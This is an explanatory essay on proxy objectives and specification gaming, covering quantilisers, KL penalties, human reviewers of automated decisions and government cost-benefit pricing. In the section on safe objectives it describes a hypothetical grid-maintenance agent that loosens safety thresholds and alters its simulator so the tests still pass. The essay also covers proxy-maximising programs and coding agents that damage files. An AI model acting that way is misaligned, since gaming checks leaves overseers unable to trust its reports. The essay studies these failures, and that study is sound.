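| 10 per cent | 10 times | 1.75 |
| 1 per cent | 100 times | 2.67 |
| 0.1 per cent | 1,000 times | 3.37 |

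Lowering *q* from 1 to 0.1 per cent adds only 0.7 standard deviations to the score but allows ten times as much harm. *Embedded Agency* warns that performance can seem to improve as someone keeps lowering *q*, until the system fails, possibly without warning. It adds that a quantiliser has no particular reason to use the same rule when it improves itself or builds another agent.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, splits the true value of an action into the stated reward and an unstated part. If the unstated part averages a loss of at most *k* over the trusted actions, and is never positive, the quantiliser's expected true value is at least

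average stated reward of its choices − *k*/*q*

Taylor proved that no other way of choosing among the trusted actions has a better guarantee if it also makes some actions up to 1/*q* times as likely as before.

The formula can fail if the unstated part is sometimes positive. Suppose half of the engineers' responses bring an unstated gain of 10, because they reassure customers, and half bring an unstated loss of 10. The average is zero, so *k* is zero and, by the formula, there should be no unstated loss. But if the harmful half scores higher on the proxy, a quantiliser with *q* at 50 per cent loses 10 every time. Carey shows that when unstated gains and losses can be any size, only plain imitation has a guarantee.

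Carey also tested quantilisers on three simulated tasks with deliberately poor proxies. In one, a hopping robot had to travel forwards, but the proxy rewarded leaning forwards, so the program that maximised it leaned over and fell. In all three tasks, the maximiser scored high on the proxy but low on the true objective, and the quantilisers did better.

The results against plain imitation were weaker. With *q* at 1 per cent, the quantiliser clearly beat imitation on the hopping task, but quantilisers did somewhat worse on the other two. One of those two, a pinball game, was the only task where the theoretical guarantee applied. This may be partly because there were too few examples, since the top 1 per cent of 380 recorded pinball games is only about four.

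Random choice can also protect against faulty reward signals. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) considers an agent that sees false rewards in some states. Suppose 100 states appear to give a reward of at least 0.9, but five of them give none. An agent that divides its time equally among the 100 gets at least 0.855 on average, while one that always seeks the highest observed reward may spend all its time in one of the five. In more general settings the paper's guarantee is weak, and its strength depends on how common high-reward states are.

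### Penalties for departing from a reference policy

A developer can let the program maximise its proxy but charge it for behaving differently from a reference policy, a way of acting that people already consider acceptable. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, write the quantity to maximise as

*λ* × average proxy reward − KL divergence from the reference policy

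Here *λ* is the optimisation pressure. The solution multiplies each policy's reference probability by e^(*λ* × proxy reward) and rescales the results to add up to 1. Developers commonly apply this penalty to language models, a practice for which Marklund and colleagues cite *Correlated Proxies*, a 2024 paper by Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan.

Suppose the reference policy picks uniformly at random from 100 responses. Fifty are good, with a true value of 1 and a proxy reward of 1. Another 49 are useless and score 0 on both. The last has a true value of −5 but a proxy reward of 2.

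| Optimisation pressure *λ* | Average true value |
|---|---|
| 0 (the reference policy) | 0.45 |
| 1 | 0.51 |
| 2 | 0.20 |
| 3 | −0.70 |
| Unlimited | −5.00 |

A little optimisation pressure helps because it moves probability from useless responses to good ones, but more pressure moves probability to the harmful response. A quantiliser does much better here if *q* is high. It averages 0.88 when *q* is 50 per cent and 0.40 when *q* is 10 per cent, which is lower than the reference policy's average.

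A quantiliser limits how many times more likely any action can become, while KL divergence averages over all actions and so allows a large increase in a rare one. Raising an action's probability from one in a million to one in a hundred makes it 10,000 times as likely, but the divergence is only about 0.08. A quantiliser with *q* at 1 per cent can have a divergence of 4.6, yet it makes no action more than 100 times as likely. Kwa and colleagues' result on heavy-tailed rewards relies on KL divergence allowing these large increases in rare actions.

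Marklund and colleagues prove a general version of the pattern in the table, which they call Goldilocks' Law. Their reference point is the best performance possible without any information about the environment or the designer's preferences, which they think of as today's level, before anyone has deployed an AI system. However little information a designer can provide, some proxy and some level of pressure will do better than this reference point. The theorem assumes only that some of the reference policies are better than others.

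It does not show how to find the right pressure or how large the improvement is, and it doesn't cover every proxy. In the railway example from Cross and colleagues, the proxy that gives a crash the highest score has a slightly negative correlation with the true value, so even slight pressure lowers the average true value. Finding the peak in practice means measuring the true value at several levels of pressure. Gao and his colleagues could do this because they used a large reward model in place of people. Stopping too early wastes much of what a capable system could offer, as Marklund and colleagues acknowledge.

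### The stated objective as evidence

A program can also treat the formula it receives as evidence of what its designer wanted. Carey cites *Inverse Reward Design*, a 2017 paper by Hadfield-Menell and others, for the idea that a system should perform well under any objective the designer might plausibly have meant.

For example, the server program's formula may not mention the backup system, and there might be a 20 per cent chance that the company cares about backups. If the designer tested the formula only on alerts that had no effect on backups, she would probably have written the same formula whether or not the company cared about them, so the omission doesn't change those odds. If isolation in response to a new alert would interrupt a backup, it might gain 10 units if backups don't matter and lose 100 if they do. The expected result is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100, or −12, so the program should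 wait or ask.

Suppose instead that her tests included interrupted backups. If she cared about backups, the chance that she would still have left them out would be only 10 per cent. The omission lowers the probability that backups matter from 20 to about 2.4 per cent, and isolation has an expected gain of about 7 units.

This method needs a list of possible objectives and a realistic account of how designers write formulas. If none of the listed objectives includes backups, they still have zero weight. The method also makes programs more cautious. A program that accounts for many ways an action might be unwelcome will often wait, and it may ask so many questions that it saves people little work.

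### Reissuing the objective at intervals

The designer may instead replace the proxy as the world changes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add this option to their model, in which maximising a fixed proxy drives every omitted attribute to its lowest level. They first consider a machine that keeps all omitted attributes constant, so that gains on a suitable proxy are also gains in true value. In the happiness and beauty example, a machine that starts with 2 of each and can't change beauty reaches a true value of 6, compared with 4.25 if it can. Such a machine is difficult to build because it must leave alone a long list of things nobody has told it about.

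Updating the proxy at each review doesn't help if the machine might destroy things for no benefit, because it could do unlimited damage before the next review. The only safe choice then is to switch it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient machine, which reduces an attribute omitted from the proxy only to free resources for one in the proxy. They define an attribute's sensitivity as the gain in true value per unit of resources spent on it. If the proxy contains the attributes with the highest sensitivities, any small improvement in the proxy also improves the true value. The designer must update the proxy before the machine's actions change the ranking of sensitivities.

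Combining both methods can reach the best possible state. At each review, the designer puts the most and least sensitive attributes in the proxy, and the machine leaves the others unchanged. The table applies this to the content website, using invented starting levels. The squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100, and the lowest attribute is always the most sensitive.

| Attributes in the proxy | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | True value |
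|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.00 | 2.00 | 6.00 | 7.00 | 16.00 |
| Revenue and well-being | 5.48 | 2.00 | 6.00 | 5.48 | 18.95 |
| Engagement and diversity | 5.48 | 4.47 | 4.47 | 5.48 | 19.90 |
| Revenue and engagement | 5.00 | 5.00 | 4.47 | 5.48 | 19.95 |
| Diversity and well-being | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 20.00 |

Maximising revenue and engagement indefinitely would have ended at 14.1. At the best state, all four sensitivities equal the shadow price of the resource limit.

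At each review, the designer needs to know which attributes matter most, including ones like well-being that are hard to measure. The machine must also work slowly relative to the time between reviews. For example, a monthly review would have come far too late for the CrowdStrike update. Finally, the machine must not prevent the designer from changing its objective.

### How much information a safe objective needs

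Marklund and colleagues estimate how much a designer would have to tell a machine at the start for its objective to avoid these problems. Their result covers objectives that score outcomes, but not those that score actions directly, such as imitating people. They imagine an agent that maintains the software of an electricity grid and tries to minimise outages while passing simulated safety tests. Many outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. A designer could forbid both tricks once she knew of them, but she couldn't list every such trick in advance.

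Marklund and colleagues call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold *T*, which lies between today's level and the level a machine would reach by pursuing an unrelated objective. To stay above it, the number of bits of information about the designer's preferences must be at least

(1/*α*) × *D*(*T*, *v*)

Here *α* is the highest probability, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome. The number *v* is the average value under an unrelated objective plus half its standard deviation, and *D* is the KL divergence between two coins that land heads with probabilities *T* and *v*.

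The factor 1/*α* arises because the designer doesn't know which outcomes will be possible. Suppose she sorts all outcomes into a million groups, and only one group will be available, but she doesn't know which. Her objective must rank a safe outcome first in most of the groups, so she has to provide information about nearly all of them.

With *T* at 0.5, *v* at 0.01 and *α* at one in a million, the bound is about 2.3 million bits, or 0.3 megabytes, smaller than many photographs. Marklund and colleagues suggest that describing just one outcome for the coding agent could take terabytes, and that the designer might need millions or billions of outcomes. But picking out a safe outcome can take much less information than describing one in full. If a quarter of all outcomes were safe, two bits would be enough. The conclusion that a safe objective is unattainable therefore requires safe outcomes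 to be extraordinarily rare, or each outcome to be extremely unlikely to be available.

The theorem also assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so a machine that learns one blackout is bad learns nothing about the next. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and prove a second version, in which the machine generalises perfectly within groups of similar outcomes but not at all between them. They argue that the bound would still be very large. People's values have much more structure than this second version assumes, and a machine that has learned from human writing may need far fewer bits from its designer. The theorem shows why an objective fixed in advance can be hard to get right, but not how hard this is for real systems.

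### A definition of catastrophic performance

Choosing among these methods requires a way to tell a disappointing result from a disastrous one. Comparing a system with the best possible one doesn't do this, because a system can fall short of the best and still be useful. Comparing it with the worst possible one sets the bar for disaster too low, because only a malicious agent would aim for that. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, use two other reference points. The baseline value *B* is what happens if nobody deploys the agent. The orthogonal value *O* is the value of a future unrelated to human preferences. Performance *V* is *η*-catastrophic, for *η* between 0 and 1, if

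*V* ≤ *η* × *O* + (1 − *η*) × *B*

A robot that knocks over a vase lowers *V* slightly below *B*, which is harmful but catastrophic only for a tiny *η*. At *η* = 1, the agent has undone all the benefits of human activity. In a small grid world with one good and one bad location, *B* is about 7.8 and *O* is zero, so performance of 3.9 or less, halfway between the two, is 0.5-catastrophic. About 4.1 of the 7.8 comes from the favourable starting position, and 3.7 from further improvements people would make without the agent.

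Marklund and colleagues define *O* precisely as the future with the shortest description as a computer program, among those that do not depend on human preferences. Their example is Minecraft, a game in which players build cities out of blocks. A very short program can fill the world with random blocks or with air, and either would erase a city. The city that the designer hates most would take a longer program to describe, so a very short program would almost certainly not produce it. Which future has the shortest description depends on the programming language, and one could invent a language in which it is the ideal city. Marklund and colleagues regard such languages as pathological, but they leave open whether there is a deeper reason why simple states tend to be bad.

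The definition applies to average performance over everything the designer is uncertain about, so a design can meet it and still carry a small risk of a large loss. Suppose the baseline is 100 and the orthogonal value is zero. A design that yields 120 in 99 cases out of 100 and zero in the other averages 118.8, so it counts as an improvement despite a 1 per cent chance of losing everything.

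## What human reviewers add and miss

Companies often deal with the remaining risk by having a person check a program's decisions and override the bad ones. A person can notice an effect that the objective function omits. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a textbook chapter, describes a system that assessed whether ill people qualified for a state-funded carer. The form had a field for foot problems, and an assessor recorded that one person had none because that person was an amputee. Someone deciding the case in person could have taken the amputation into account, but the form had no place for it.

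A person can also recognise a situation that nobody had in mind when setting the weights. The head of security was thinking of ordinary customer records when she set her rate of 2,500 records per hour of downtime, but an engineer might know that today's records include the addresses of people hiding from violent partners. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) adds that nobody can list every sequence of actions an AI agent might take, so tests before release will miss some failures and people have to supervise the agent while it runs. Researchers have studied how well people do this in courts, laboratories and software teams.

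### Overrides by bail judges

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided in an American city between 2016 and 2020. By law, the judges could consider only the risk that a defendant would miss a court date or be arrested again before trial. An algorithm scored this risk and recommended release or detention. Judges overrode 12 per cent of its recommendations to release and 54 per cent of its recommendations to detain.

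A judge may override the algorithm because she disagrees with its forecast, or because she puts more weight on liberty than its cut-off implies. To separate these reasons, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with an algorithm that released the same share of defendants, choosing those with the lowest risk scores. A judge who differed from the algorithm only in being more lenient would do as well as it did in this comparison.

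Nobody can observe what detained defendants would have done if released. But cases reached the judges almost at random, and the most lenient judges released nearly everyone with a given score. The researchers could therefore use those judges' results to estimate how all defendants with that score would have behaved if released.

At the same release rates, the judges' decisions led to 2.4 percentage points more misconduct than the algorithm's would have, an increase of 15 per cent. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70 per cent made overrides that were no better than random. The remaining 10 per cent did better than the algorithm, and in a survey they gave more importance to mental health, drug use and financial resources, which the algorithm did not consider, while the weaker judges gave more importance to demographic factors such as race.

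The judges had little chance to notice what the algorithm missed, because they usually decided from a written report before a hearing that lasted less than five minutes. They also had a single goal that researchers could measure. A reviewer whose job is to notice omitted effects is harder to score, because the score may omit the same effects.

Evidence from other fields is mixed. Angelova and colleagues cite a study in which hiring managers who often overrode recommendations made worse hires. They also cite one in which doctors and their close relatives followed medication guidelines less often than other patients, perhaps because they knew more.

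Reviewers may also want to avoid blame. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, found that when an algorithm recommended leniency, judges' lenient bail decisions increased by 30 to 40 per cent in marginal cases. One explanation is that judges risk less blame for a mistaken decision if the algorithm recommended it. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that judges followed recommendations to detain much more often just before re-election, with little change in defendants' misconduct.

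### When adding a person helps

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse (95 per cent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39) than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better.

The result depended on who was better to begin with. Where people alone beat the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46 standard deviations. Where the AI alone was better, adding a person made the results worse by 0.54. One study used the same design for three tasks, including these two:

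| Share of correct answers | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81 per cent | 73 per cent | 90 per cent |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55 per cent | 73 per cent | 69 per cent |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. If so, a reviewer may become less useful as the system improves, unless she has information it lacks. The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, so they did not include recent agents.

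People may also have had too little chance to learn. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalysed the same studies and found tentative evidence of better results where participants learned whether their answers had been right. AI explanations were associated with better results when participants got this feedback and worse results when they did not. Security staff who leave a server running may not get such feedback, because they may never learn that an intruder was on it.

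### Checking the work of AI agents

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people a coding agent and six short programming tasks. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a fault that the automatic checks did not detect. Participants knew that these checks covered only basic functions, but they found and fixed the fault in only 28 of 71 cases (39 per cent). In 34 of the other 43 cases, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

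A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. When a hidden fault came immediately after a task whose checks had failed, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 cases. With one sound task in between, they fixed it in 1 of 11. The second figure comes from only six people, so the true rate could be quite different. The overall success rate rose from 28 per cent in the first round to 51 per cent in the second, after participants had seen how their earlier solutions performed. This feedback may have helped, but practice could also explain the improvement.

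Better displays do not necessarily make reviewers more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, on an agent that operates a web browser. In the first, people working with the agent gave a wrong answer in 10 of 12 attempts to calculate what a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. A redesigned display later helped people find errors faster but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy. When they missed an error, they were more confident than people using the old display. Those who accepted wrong answers often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable.

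In everyday use, some people stop checking altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and damaged files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them, and in 80 of those the user had let the agent act without asking for approval. These users would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of requests per session. Other users approved commands without being able to see their effects, such as running a script when the request did not show its contents.

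### The Tempe crash

In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's software was driving, with a human operator behind the wheel. The table follows the US National Transportation Safety Board's report on the crash, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | Event |
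|---|---|
| 5.6 | The software detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | It switches between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", ignoring her earlier positions after each change |
| 1.2 | It predicts a collision and suppresses braking for one second |
| 0.2 | It sounds an alarm and plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | The operator starts to steer away, at 39 miles per hour |

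Uber had added the one-second delay because it was concerned that false alarms could make the car brake hard or swerve for no reason. In the previous year and a half, Uber's self-driving test cars had been in 37 crashes and other incidents, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the test car from behind. The NTSB does not say how many of these followed unnecessary braking.

After the delay, the software would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. In effect, the design gave no value to slowing the car before a collision it couldn't prevent. Uber had also disabled Volvo's own emergency braking while its software was driving, partly because the two radar systems could interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations, its system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and reduced the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three.

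Uber relied on the operator to handle emergencies, but the software did not alert her when the one-second delay began. She was streaming a video on her phone and had spent 34 per cent of the driving time looking down. The NTSB estimates that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react. It named her inattention as the probable cause and Uber's poor oversight of its operators as a contributing factor. Supervisors rarely watched the recordings from the camera facing her. Less than five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, as Fortune (2019) reported.

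The NTSB describes the operator's distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people stop monitoring a system adequately because it rarely fails. She had completed the same route 73 times with the software driving. When failures are rare, looking away almost never has consequences, so experience does little to discourage it.

A reviewer's suspicions are also less reliable when faulty decisions are rare. Suppose she correctly identifies 95 per cent of faulty decisions and 95 per cent of sound ones. If half of all decisions are faulty, 95 per cent of her suspicions are correct. If one in a thousand is faulty, only about 2 per cent of her suspicions are correct, and she may learn to ignore them.

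### How people weigh rare losses

An attentive reviewer can still misjudge a small risk. According to prospect theory, people give small stated probabilities too much weight but may treat very small ones as zero. In *Insurance for Low-Probability Hazards* (1993), Gary McClelland, William Schulze and Don Coursey offered people insurance against an unlikely loss. Some bid nothing, and others bid far more than the expected loss.

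A recent event can change how a reviewer handles later cases. In the bail study, the weaker judges detained more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release. Angelova and colleagues found no detectable change in misconduct rates as a result. Similarly, an engineer who has just dealt with a break-in might isolate servers in response to alerts she would normally ignore.

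As with the car safety devices, people often respond weakly to the size of a loss. In the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues asked people how much they would pay to save birds from dying in oil ponds. The average was $80 for 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000. If reviewers respond to data leaks the same way, they will treat a leak of a million records much like a leak of 10,000, although the program's threshold for the larger leak is a hundred times lower.

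### Taboo trade-offs and hidden weights

Many people object to anyone even considering certain trade-offs. In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (2000), the psychologist Philip Tetlock and colleagues asked participants to judge a hospital administrator who could pay for a boy's life-saving operation or spend the money on other hospital needs. Participants judged him more harshly if he thought about it for a long time, even if he chose to save the boy. When he had to choose between two boys, they thought better of him for taking his time. Tetlock calls an exchange of money for a life a taboo trade-off, and a choice between two lives a tragic one.

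Jurors may punish companies for weighing safety against cost. In *Corporate Risk Analysis: A Reckless Act?* (2000), the economist W. Kip Viscusi asked mock jurors to set damages against a car maker that had decided against a safety improvement. They tended to punish the company more if it had first compared the costs and benefits. They also tended to award more if the company had used a higher value for a life, even though a higher value leads a company to pay for more safety. Viscusi suggests that jurors used the company's figure as a starting point and went above it to send a message.

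An analysis also shows that the company knew about the danger, which could be a legitimate reason for a larger award. But this does not explain why the award should be larger when the company used a higher value of life. Viscusi's participants read short summaries and answered individually, so a real jury might decide differently after a trial and group deliberation.

Companies that expect this reaction have a reason not to write down their weights. A lawyer could read the rate of 2,500 records per hour of downtime aloud in court. A cut-off of 80 on a detector's score also implies a rate, but it looks like a technical setting. Requiring an engineer to approve each decision hides the trade-off even better, because she never has to state a rate. The company then avoids an embarrassing document but loses the chance to check whether its decisions are consistent.

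### Which decisions repay a reviewer's time

Reviewing is itself a cost-benefit decision. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, recommend intervening when the expected loss avoided is at least as large as the added cost. For an alert that the server program would otherwise ignore, this means

*p* × *d* × (*L* − *c*) − (1 − *p*) × *f* × *c* ≥ *r*

*p*, *L* and *c* mean the same as in the threshold formula. The engineer recognises a real intruder with probability *d* and isolates a harmless server with probability *f*. Her time costs *r*.

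As in the earlier example, suppose *p* is 0.1 per cent, *L* is 500 hours of downtime and *c* is one hour. If *d* is 39 per cent, the success rate in the programming study, and *f* is 2 per cent, a review saves about 0.175 hours of downtime. At $300 per hour of downtime, that is worth about $52. A ten-minute review by an engineer paid $60 an hour costs $10, so it is worthwhile.

But reviewing a thousand such alerts a day would take 167 hours of work. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) points out that each case sent to a reviewer uses up attention and makes her more likely to approve the next one without thinking. If *d* fell to 9 per cent, the rate in the programming study when a sound task came in between, each review would save about $7, less than it cost. The company would do better to send her only the alerts with the highest expected loss.

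For some alerts, even free reviews would not help. If *p* were 0.01 per cent and *d* were still 39 per cent, the engineer's false alarms would cost slightly more than she saved by catching intrusions.

The amount of review needed also depends on the system. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76 per cent reliability, one needed people to review 39.2 per cent of its work and the other 29.6 per cent. A company therefore cannot work out how many reviewers it will need from accuracy alone.

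Xu and colleagues tested their approach on 1,000 recorded runs of a coding agent. Intervening according to the expected loss reduced the average loss in the worst 5 per cent of cases by 72 per cent. They calculated the losses from written rules because insurers do not yet have a public record of claims for damage by AI agents.

A review also has to finish before the harm occurs. The Tempe software detected the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact, too late to hand the decision to anyone. When an alert is urgent, the server program can isolate the server immediately, and an engineer can reconnect it if the alert was false.

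### Does required oversight legitimise poor systems?

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Ben Green, 2022) examines 41 such policies and argues that people usually can't provide the oversight they require. Requiring oversight can then make a faulty algorithm seem acceptable, and shift blame from the officials and vendors who chose it to the employee who approved its output. Companies also depend on human oversight. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a survey of 86 AI agent systems in use, 74 per cent of which relied mainly on human evaluation.

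Defenders of oversight can reply that, without it, nobody would correct the amputee's form. Some reviewers also do well. One in ten bail judges beat the algorithm, and advanced programmers fixed 57 per cent of the hidden faults, compared with 17 per cent for beginners. Choosing reviewers more carefully and giving them better feedback might therefore improve reviews.

This reply supports oversight by people who have shown they can do it, which is close to Green's own proposal. He wants government agencies to justify using an algorithm before they adopt it and provide evidence that the planned oversight works, with public review of both. A company could apply the same standard by planting known errors among the decisions its engineers review, much as it can plant simulated intrusions. If the engineers catch only 9 per cent of the errors, their approval is little evidence that a decision was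 sound.

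## How institutions set and review the price of a trade-off

Reviewers check individual decisions, but somebody also has to choose the weights behind those decisions and correct the weights if they are wrong. Governments have decades of experience with this. They publish prices for risks of death and illness, and companies, campaigners and courts dispute them.

### The value of a statistical life

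Suppose 100,000 people each face a 1 in 100,000 risk of dying from some hazard, and each would pay $100 to remove it. Together they would pay $10 million, and removing the hazard would prevent one death on average. Economists call this $10 million the value of a statistical life. If each person would pay only $10, the value would be $1 million, an example given in *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits* from Resources for the Future, a Washington research institute. The institute stresses that the figure is not the value of a human life. It describes what people would pay for small reductions in risk, and most people would not accept any sum in exchange for certain death.

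Economists estimate the value of preventing a death from the extra pay that dangerous jobs attract, from what people spend on safer cars and bicycle helmets, and from surveys. The current figure in the US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) is $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012. The department still uses the method it adopted in 2013 and adjusts the result for inflation and growth in real incomes. At the current figure, a crash barrier that costs $40 million would pass if it prevented three deaths, valued at $42.6 million, but not if it prevented only two.

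Critics object that willingness to pay depends on income. A poor family may pay little for safety because it has little money, so an agency that used each group's own figure would protect rich districts first. US agencies avoid this by using one average for everyone, but this departs from the idea that the figure reflects what the people at risk would choose. A poor town might prefer cheaper electricity to a safety measure justified by the national average.

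The estimates also depend on people understanding small risks and being able to act on them. Workers may not know how dangerous their jobs are, or may have no safer job to choose. In surveys, people's answers change too little with the size of the risk, as in the study of car safety devices. Resources for the Future replies that economists have published hundreds of studies, and that a recent OECD review compared 277 of them from 49 countries. That much evidence makes a very inaccurate average less likely, but it doesn't remove errors that most of the studies share.

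Another difficulty is that a single value treats the death of a child and the death of an 80-year-old as equally bad. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission used to double the adult value for children, but dropped this policy in February 2026. Its notice in the Federal Register (2026) cites the economist W. Kip Viscusi, who had written that there was "no sound rationale" for the commission's approach.

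A more basic objection is that a person who would pay $100 to escape a risk has not agreed to let a factory impose that risk on her whenever doing so saves the factory $101. People usually demand more to accept a new risk than they would pay to remove an existing one, and a regulator can't determine which amount to use by running better surveys.

### American rules for cost-benefit analysis

Since 1993, an order by President Clinton has required US federal agencies to assess the costs and benefits of their major regulations. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the president's office, oversees this work. OMB's guidance on best practice is Circular A-4, which dates from 2003, as Robinson explains in *Guidance Is Not Enough*.

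Under the circular, an agency compares its preferred rule with reasonable alternatives and reports the range of likely results with their probabilities. It also counts side effects, both good and bad. If the agency can't price a benefit, the circular recommends working out how large that benefit would have to be for the rule to break even. For example, if a stricter limit costs $142 million and its main benefit is fewer deaths, it breaks even at ten deaths prevented, using the transport department's figure of $14.2 million per death. The agency may be able to judge whether the limit would prevent more than ten deaths even if it can't estimate the number precisely.

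OMB replaced the circular in November 2023. *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* notes that the new version used a default discount rate of 2 per cent, while the old one had used 3 and 7 per cent. A discount rate is a value weight on future costs and benefits relative to present ones. A benefit of $1 billion that arrives in 50 years is worth $372 million today at 2 per cent, $228 million at 3 per cent and $34 million at 7 per cent. A rule that costs $100 million now and produces that benefit would therefore pass a cost-benefit test at 2 or 3 per cent but fail at 7 per cent.

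The 2023 version also recommended considering effects worldwide and included a method for giving more weight to people with lower incomes. At the suggested value of the method's main setting, a dollar for someone on half the median income counts as about $2.60. The weighting partly answers the objection about income, but it requires a further judgement about how quickly money loses value as people get richer.

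The new Circular A-4 was to apply to proposed rules from March 2024 and to most final rules from January 2025 (GW Regulatory Studies Center, *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A4*, 2023). On 31 January 2025, President Trump ordered OMB to revoke it and reinstate the 2003 text (White House, *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation*, 2025). That April, OMB's director, Russell Vought, revoked the new version of a companion circular on discount rates and reinstated the old one (*Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94*, 2025).

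Trump's order requires agencies to identify ten existing rules for repeal for each new one, and to offset the new rule's costs with the savings. The Cato Institute's *Another Trump Turn from Reaganism* argues that agencies are then effectively comparing a new rule's costs with the savings from repeal instead of with the rule's benefits. A rule that costs $1 million and prevents $100 million of harm needs the same offset as one that costs $1 million and prevents nothing.

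### Health benefits without a price

In January 2026 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) stopped putting a money value on the health benefits of reducing ozone and fine-particle pollution. It made the change in a rule on new gas turbines' emissions of nitrogen oxides, which contribute to both. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *Cost Benefit Analysis in Clean Air Act Rulemaking* (2026) describes the rule as otherwise routine, part of a review that the law requires every eight years.

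The agency gives its reasons in the economic analysis for the rule, writing that its earlier figures gave the public "a false sense of precision" (EPA, 2026). Those figures often relied on a national average benefit for each ton of pollution removed, although a ton does more harm near a city than in a desert. The agency also considers the effects less certain where the air already meets national standards. It says it will keep estimating emissions and will resume pricing their effects when it is confident enough in the modelling.

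EPA continued to put a dollar value on the costs. It estimated that the rule would save turbine operators between $34 million and $87 million over the first eight years, at a discount rate of 3 per cent. These figures are uncertain too. The agency assumed that companies would build two to four turbines of a certain type every five years, and it said it had probably overestimated the compliance cost per affected turbine. It also counted 30 years of fuel savings for each new high-efficiency turbine, while its emissions table stops in 2032.

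The Clean Air Task Force, Environmental Defense Fund, Natural Resources Defense Council and Sierra Club (2026) asked EPA to reconsider, pointing out that the agency's 2024 analysis valued the draft rule's health benefits at $107 million to $505 million. The draft would have cut nitrogen oxide emissions by 2,659 tons in 2032. The final rule cuts them by 15 to 296 tons and may increase them slightly in some earlier years.

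The groups argue that an agency that puts a dollar value on costs but not on benefits in effect treats the benefits as zero. They cite a passage in the Clean Air Act that forbids a default value of zero for benefits in certain reports to Congress unless specific data support it. They concede that the passage doesn't directly govern rules like this one, but take it as a sign of what Congress wanted. Resources for the Future adds that expert panels have repeatedly found that fine particles cause early deaths, and that the evidence supports counting harm at levels below the national standards as well as above them.

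A single figure can hide a great deal of uncertainty, as EPA says, and the top of its 2024 range was almost five times the bottom. That is a reason to publish the range, as the agency had done, because even the lowest figure was far from zero. The range does not show that the stricter draft was the better rule, since EPA had meanwhile raised its estimate of what the pollution controls would cost, an increase the groups also dispute. Readers of the final rule can't weigh the costs against the health benefits, because it gives the costs in dollars but describes asthma and early death only in words.

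EPA has since also left health benefits out of rules on vehicles, coal and oil power plants and wood products, according to an opinion article, Mother Jones' *Trump’s EPA is using this sneaky tactic* (2026). The agency's head, Lee Zeldin, had said in January that it would still consider lives saved when it set limits, and the article argues that these rules prove him wrong.

In September 2026 EPA repealed most limits on greenhouse gases from power plants. Officials said the limits drove up energy costs (Los Angeles Times, *EPA scraps power plant emissions limits in sweeping rollback*, 2026). Burning more coal and gas also produces more fine particles and ozone. According to Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding*, the health benefits lost to the repeal are worth more than double the savings EPA claims. This estimate comes from a critic of the policy and depends on forecasts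 of electricity demand up to 2050. Even if the lost health benefits were worth half the estimate, they would exceed the claimed savings, so the repeal would have a net benefit only if health were left out of the calculation.

### NICE and the price of a healthy year

Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the National Health Service (NHS) in England on which medicines to buy. It measures benefit in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), so two years at half of full health count as one QALY. Its committees divide a medicine's extra cost by the QALYs it adds compared with current treatment. If a new medicine costs £14,000 more per patient and adds half a QALY, the extra cost is £28,000 per QALY.

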